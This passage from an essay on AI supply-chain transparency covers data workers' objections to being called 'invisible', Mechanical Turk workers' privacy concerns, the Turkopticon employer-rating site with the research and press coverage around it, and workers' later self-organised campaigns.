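African data workers object to the word "invisible" for a different reason. Pidoux and colleagues, who include members of a moderators' union, warn that calling these workers "invisible" or an "underclass" can undermine their "struggle for recognition". They take that phrase from the philosopher Axel Honneth, who argued that people's self-worth depends partly on how much others value their work. The union members on the team have degrees in subjects such as psychology and international relations. They want employers to treat moderation as skilled work, and a campaign that presents them only as victims doesn't help them achieve this. Pidoux and colleagues still call the supply chain itself invisible,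 so they object to the label for workers and not to the claim that companies disclose too little.

Some workers would rather not be seen. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Our Privacy Needs to be Protected at All Costs*, surveyed 435 Mechanical Turk workers about their experiences of privacy, since earlier research had found that crowdsourcing can expose workers' identities. According to Irani and Silberman, some workers feared losing their accounts if they spoke out. Privacy gives such workers a good case for keeping their names off a company's website, but they have no obvious interest in the company not disclosing that it employs people, how many it employs or what it pays them.

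### What Turkopticon made visible

Turkopticon let workers watch employers. Its name plays on the panopticon, the prison Jeremy Bentham designed so that inmates would never know whether a guard was watching. Turkopticon tested what visibility can do for workers, and it had two very different results.

In 2008, Irani and Silberman asked Mechanical Turk workers to write a bill of rights. The workers' complaints included employers who refused to pay and gave no reason, impossible time limits and low wages. A site where workers could review employers opened the following year. Its browser extension displayed workers' ratings for pay, speed of payment, fairness and communication beside each employer's tasks. Silberman and Irani's *Operating an employer reputation system* reports 290,000 reviews of 42,000 employers by January 2016, though only about 1,000 workers posted in an average month. Disputes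 over how to review sometimes grew vicious, and some users harassed others.

Turkopticon's ratings of employers were informative. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, by Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, describes two experiments on Mechanical Turk. In one, a worker did tasks without knowing the employers' reputations, and the results implied that working only for the good employers would raise wages by 40 per cent. The other varied employers' reputations and found that employers with good reputations attracted work of the same quality at twice the rate. Decent employers therefore gained from the ratings. This doesn't prove that Turkopticon raised pay across the platform, because badly rated employers could still hire people who had never heard of the site.

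Newspapers and magazines then made the workers visible to everybody else. Between 2009 and 2015 Turkopticon attracted 15 articles, with headlines such as "The Dystopian Digital Sweatshop that Makes the Internet Run". Journalists reported earnings of $1 to $2 an hour, figures from Irani and Silberman's informal surveys, and expected readers to be shocked. Kristy Milland, who ran the workers' forum Turker Nation, noticed that new employers also learned from the articles how little they could pay for data processing, and flocked to the site expecting to pay that little. Other workers saw the same thing, according to Irani and Sengul-Jones's conversation. Nobody counted these employers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

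Workers also disliked how the articles portrayed them. One pointed out that the articles made them look like dopes waiting for clever designers to rescue them. Few articles mentioned that workers ran their own forums, wrote their own software and taught employers how to design tasks. A start-up offered to buy Turkopticon from its designers, who refused because the workers' reviews gave the site its value. After these experiences, Irani and Silberman would help with a story only if the journalist also spoke to workers.

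Protecting workers from bargain-hunting employers would be a weak excuse for most AI companies to keep quiet about them. The articles did harm because Mechanical Turk was an open market, where any reader with a bank account could start hiring workers the same day. A chatbot user who learns that people ranked its answers can't hire those people for less.

Milland later organised a campaign of workers' letters to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, and this time The Atlantic and the Financial Times presented workers as the organisers. Turkopticon also became a worker-led campaign. In *Tech Workers in Solidarity with Turkers*, Stanley speaks as its lead organiser and as a Mechanical Turk worker from rural West Virginia. She and her fellow organisers asked engineers and AI researchers for support because Mechanical Turk workers' labour was essential to building machine learning systems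 but brought them neither rewards nor credit.
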